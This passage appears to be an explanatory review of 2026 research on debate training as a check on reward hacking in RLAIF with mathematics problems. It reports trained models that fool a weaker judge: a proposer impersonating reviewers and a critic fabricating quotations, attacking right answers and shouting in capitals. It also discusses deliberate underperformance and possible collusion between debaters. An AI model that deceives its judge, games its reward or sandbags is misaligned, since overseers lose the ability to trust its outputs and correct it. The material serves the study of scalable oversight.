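However, several features of the experiment may have hidden a benefit. The critic could not reason privately, so it often named two or three flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which would make a judge suspicious. Selection among the proposers' solutions may also have been too weak for a better critic to matter. The method also chooses among solutions to one problem at a time, so a proposer cannot learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next.

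### Training a proposer and critic against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class for many steps. The model played both proposer and critic, and the judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, and half were held out for testing.

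The judge read each exchange eight times and gave a verdict each time. The proposer's reward was the share of readings in which the judge found its final answer correct, and the critic's reward was one minus that share. Both could reason at length in private, but the critic's visible text was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over.

| Version | What the judge reads | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
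|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | The solution | r | None |
| Debate | The solution and the critique | r | 1 − r |
| Debate with rebuttal | The solution, the critique and the proposer's reply | r | 1 − r |
| Verified answers | No judge takes part | 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 | None |

The version without a critic is ordinary RLAIF, with an AI judge supplying the reward. The version with verified answers approximates the best possible result, because it never rewards a wrong answer as if it were right. The researchers used the known answers for training only in this version. In the others, they used them only to measure what was happening. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems alone. The proposer started out slightly worse than the judge but soon overtook it.

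To see whether the judge was being fooled, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the number of right answers it rejects, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP the number of wrong answers it accepts. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

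Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 63 of them and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 87% and its MCC is 0.69. After the proposer becomes more persuasive, the judge accepts 69 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 75%, but its MCC falls to 0.33. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.93, although its answers are no better.

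Something similar happened in the version without a critic, where the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. In debate, the MCC remained stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

### How large was the benefit?

On the test problems, the proposer's peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with verified answers. The researchers describe debate's gain as a share of the gap between the other two:

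(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is sensitive to small changes because the whole gap is less than 5 points. There was only one run with verified answers, and the percentage would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

The other figures pool three runs without a critic and four debate runs, which differed in their word limits and prompts. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

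They consider the stable accuracy more important than the higher peak. A developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that reaches 72.6% and then declines may produce a much worse model in practice.

Part of this stability may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that learns mathematics more slowly might also take longer to learn to fool the judge, and the main comparison does not separate this from the effect of the critic. Slower learning is unlikely to explain all of the stability, though. When the researchers matched players from slightly earlier and later points in training, neither the proposer nor the critic seemed to improve consistently after about 40% of the steps, yet accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

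They also tried simpler remedies that need no critic. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions sped up the hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later.

### A lone proposer is a trained consultant

Training a proposer without a critic is a form of open consultancy. It corresponds to the opening-only form because the judge cannot ask questions. Arnesen and colleagues' consultant could not choose its answer and could increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive. The lone proposer could also increase its reward by solving more problems, which it did at first.

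Roger argued in 2024 that training an open consultant would lead to honest answers if the truth is easier to argue for. The early rise in accuracy fits this idea. The later fall shows that the truth can lose this advantage once the model finds tricks that make any answer convincing.

One problem in the paper shows how such a trick works. During the day, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile, in order. When there is time, the secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

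The proposer counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, since any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, and assumed that letter 9 would arrive and be typed before all of them. But letter 9 might already be finished, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 could take any of k + 1 places in the order or already be finished, which makes k + 2 cases. Adding k + 2 over all 128 possibilities gives 704.

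The proposer also filled its solution with imagined reviews, which included comments on how easily the judge would follow the argument and the remark "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the prompts' name for the critic, but this version had no critic. The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted 128.

About 90% of the lone proposer's solutions included such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

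These tricks also transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With verified answers, the model earned much more reward on training problems than on test problems, but this gap was far smaller with the judge. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the gap grew much more with verified answers than with the judge, where it grew only a little. They suggest that the judge makes the same kinds of error on many questions, while each mathematical problem may require something different.

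This may explain a conflict with Gould and colleagues' results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics that did not learn were no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Gould and colleagues found that a fixed critic was enough, but their proposer could not learn a trick that would defeat that critic on every problem.

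### When the critic hacks the judge

In debate, the proposer stopped impersonating other speakers, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic could also be very useful, as in one debate where the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression. The proposer calculated a limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in a few sentences that no three positive numbers would produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution.

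But the critic earns reward for defeating right answers as well as wrong ones. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, and by the end it rarely did. In most runs its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, but it learned to attack them anyway. A different prompt asking for the strongest evidence against the solution produced the same behaviour. Some of its objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem and seldom won a majority of the judge's verdicts.

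Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge tended to mistake length for quality. The proposer's accuracy also collapsed in these runs, according to the DeepMind blog post. Even with word limits, the critic wrote in capitals and bold text, and told the judge that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

The researchers compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case for a client whether or not the client is guilty. The developer discards the critic after training, so its lies matter only if the judge believes them. A word limit makes this less likely, but it may also leave the critic without room to explain a subtle error.

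Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results with a similar method, also training a proposer and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse.

These two results can occur together. What teaches the proposer to be right is the difference

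P(judge accepts | answer is right) − P(judge accepts | answer is wrong)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, but the critic becomes so harsh that the judge accepts only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 81% to just under 50%. But a right answer is still 25 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, so training on the verdicts can still improve the proposer. If the critic defeats every answer, this difference is zero and the verdicts provide no useful training signal.

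Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, to leave it something to learn. Some of the proposer's improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models, and it updated all of the trained model's parameters.

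These differences may not be the whole explanation. The DeepMind critic also hacked the judge until the researchers limited its text, so the balance between the players may matter as much as the difficulty of the problems. No experiment has yet trained both sets of models on the same problems with the same limits.

A further test suggests that the judge may also prevent an honest critic from succeeding. The researchers froze the proposer and used the right answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. Ordinary debate training gives the critic even less incentive to lead the judge to the truth, because it doesn't reward the critic for confirming a right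 answer.

### Weaker judges and the value of a reply

The standard judge could solve many of the problems itself. To test a judge that had to rely on the debaters, the researchers prevented it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

The lone proposer hacked this weakened judge very quickly. Debate slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate on the test problems as it had been in debate with the standard judge. The reply had made no difference with the standard judge, which the critique alone had kept reliable.

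This is some of the best evidence that replies matter. When the proposer could not reply, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the weakened judge often believed the critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where no model was trained, rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts.

The critic still bluffed when the proposer could reply, and the proposer used accusations and capital letters too. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply. The researchers call this tentative evidence for extra turns, because neither player argued as the researchers had hoped.

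### Models that start out trying to mislead

In another set of runs, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong final answer and hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training continued, it began to solve the problems correctly instead, because right answers won more often. Its accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as in the runs without the instruction.

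The lone proposer also learned to ignore the instruction, so this effect does not depend on debate. With the standard judge, debate still kept its usual advantage afterwards, while the lone proposer later hacked the judge.

The researchers then told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic was supposed to defend wrong answers and attack right ones, and it kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts were less accurate than in ordinary debate, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same. As in the example of the harsh critic, the proposer can learn from a poor judge as long as right answers still win more often than wrong ones.

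An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, because a model can stop following it. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (September 2026) set up small models to underperform on one topic and tested how well debate training restored their accuracy on it. In one experiment, accuracy recovered more slowly when the judge was weaker. In another, it recovered more slowly when the debates were longer, and the choice of judge made little difference.

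These results give some support to the worry in Buhl and colleagues' safety case about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce. However, Brown and colleagues think recovery was slower in the second experiment because what the models learned on other topics transferred poorly to the affected one, not because of clever deception. The judges often penalised the attempts to underperform. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not test realistic remedies.

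Longer debates therefore helped in one setting and slowed learning in another. A reply can expose a false objection, but it also adds text between a model's first answer and its reward, which makes it harder to determine during training which parts of the debate led to the reward.

Debate training also relies on both players trying to win. The DeepMind researchers warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to start with models that do not collude and use the competition to keep them that way, but their experiments did not include models that had learned to collude.

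### Mathematics as a test

The researchers could detect the hacking because they could compare every verdict on a math problem with a known answer. Using mathematics may also have made hacking easier to prevent, because a critic can point to a false step in a calculation. There may be no equally clear way to refute a misleading research plan or a bad judgment about competing values. The researchers expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments on such tasks.

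In another respect, their version of mathematics was harder than debate needs to be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a real mistake, the answer might still be right by luck, so the judge would have to work out the solution to be sure. In the theory of debate, finding one false step usually settles the debate. Rewarding the proposer for a correct final answer also gives it no reason to fix bad reasoning that happens to lead there, although the same is true of training with verified answers.

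The DeepMind team plans to try debate on tasks that have no automatic check. The blog post suggests using a more powerful model in place of the answer key, while smaller models debate and judge. This would show whether a proposer had learned to fool the smaller judge. But a trick that also fooled the larger model would look like an improvement, and models from the same family may well be fooled by the same tricks.
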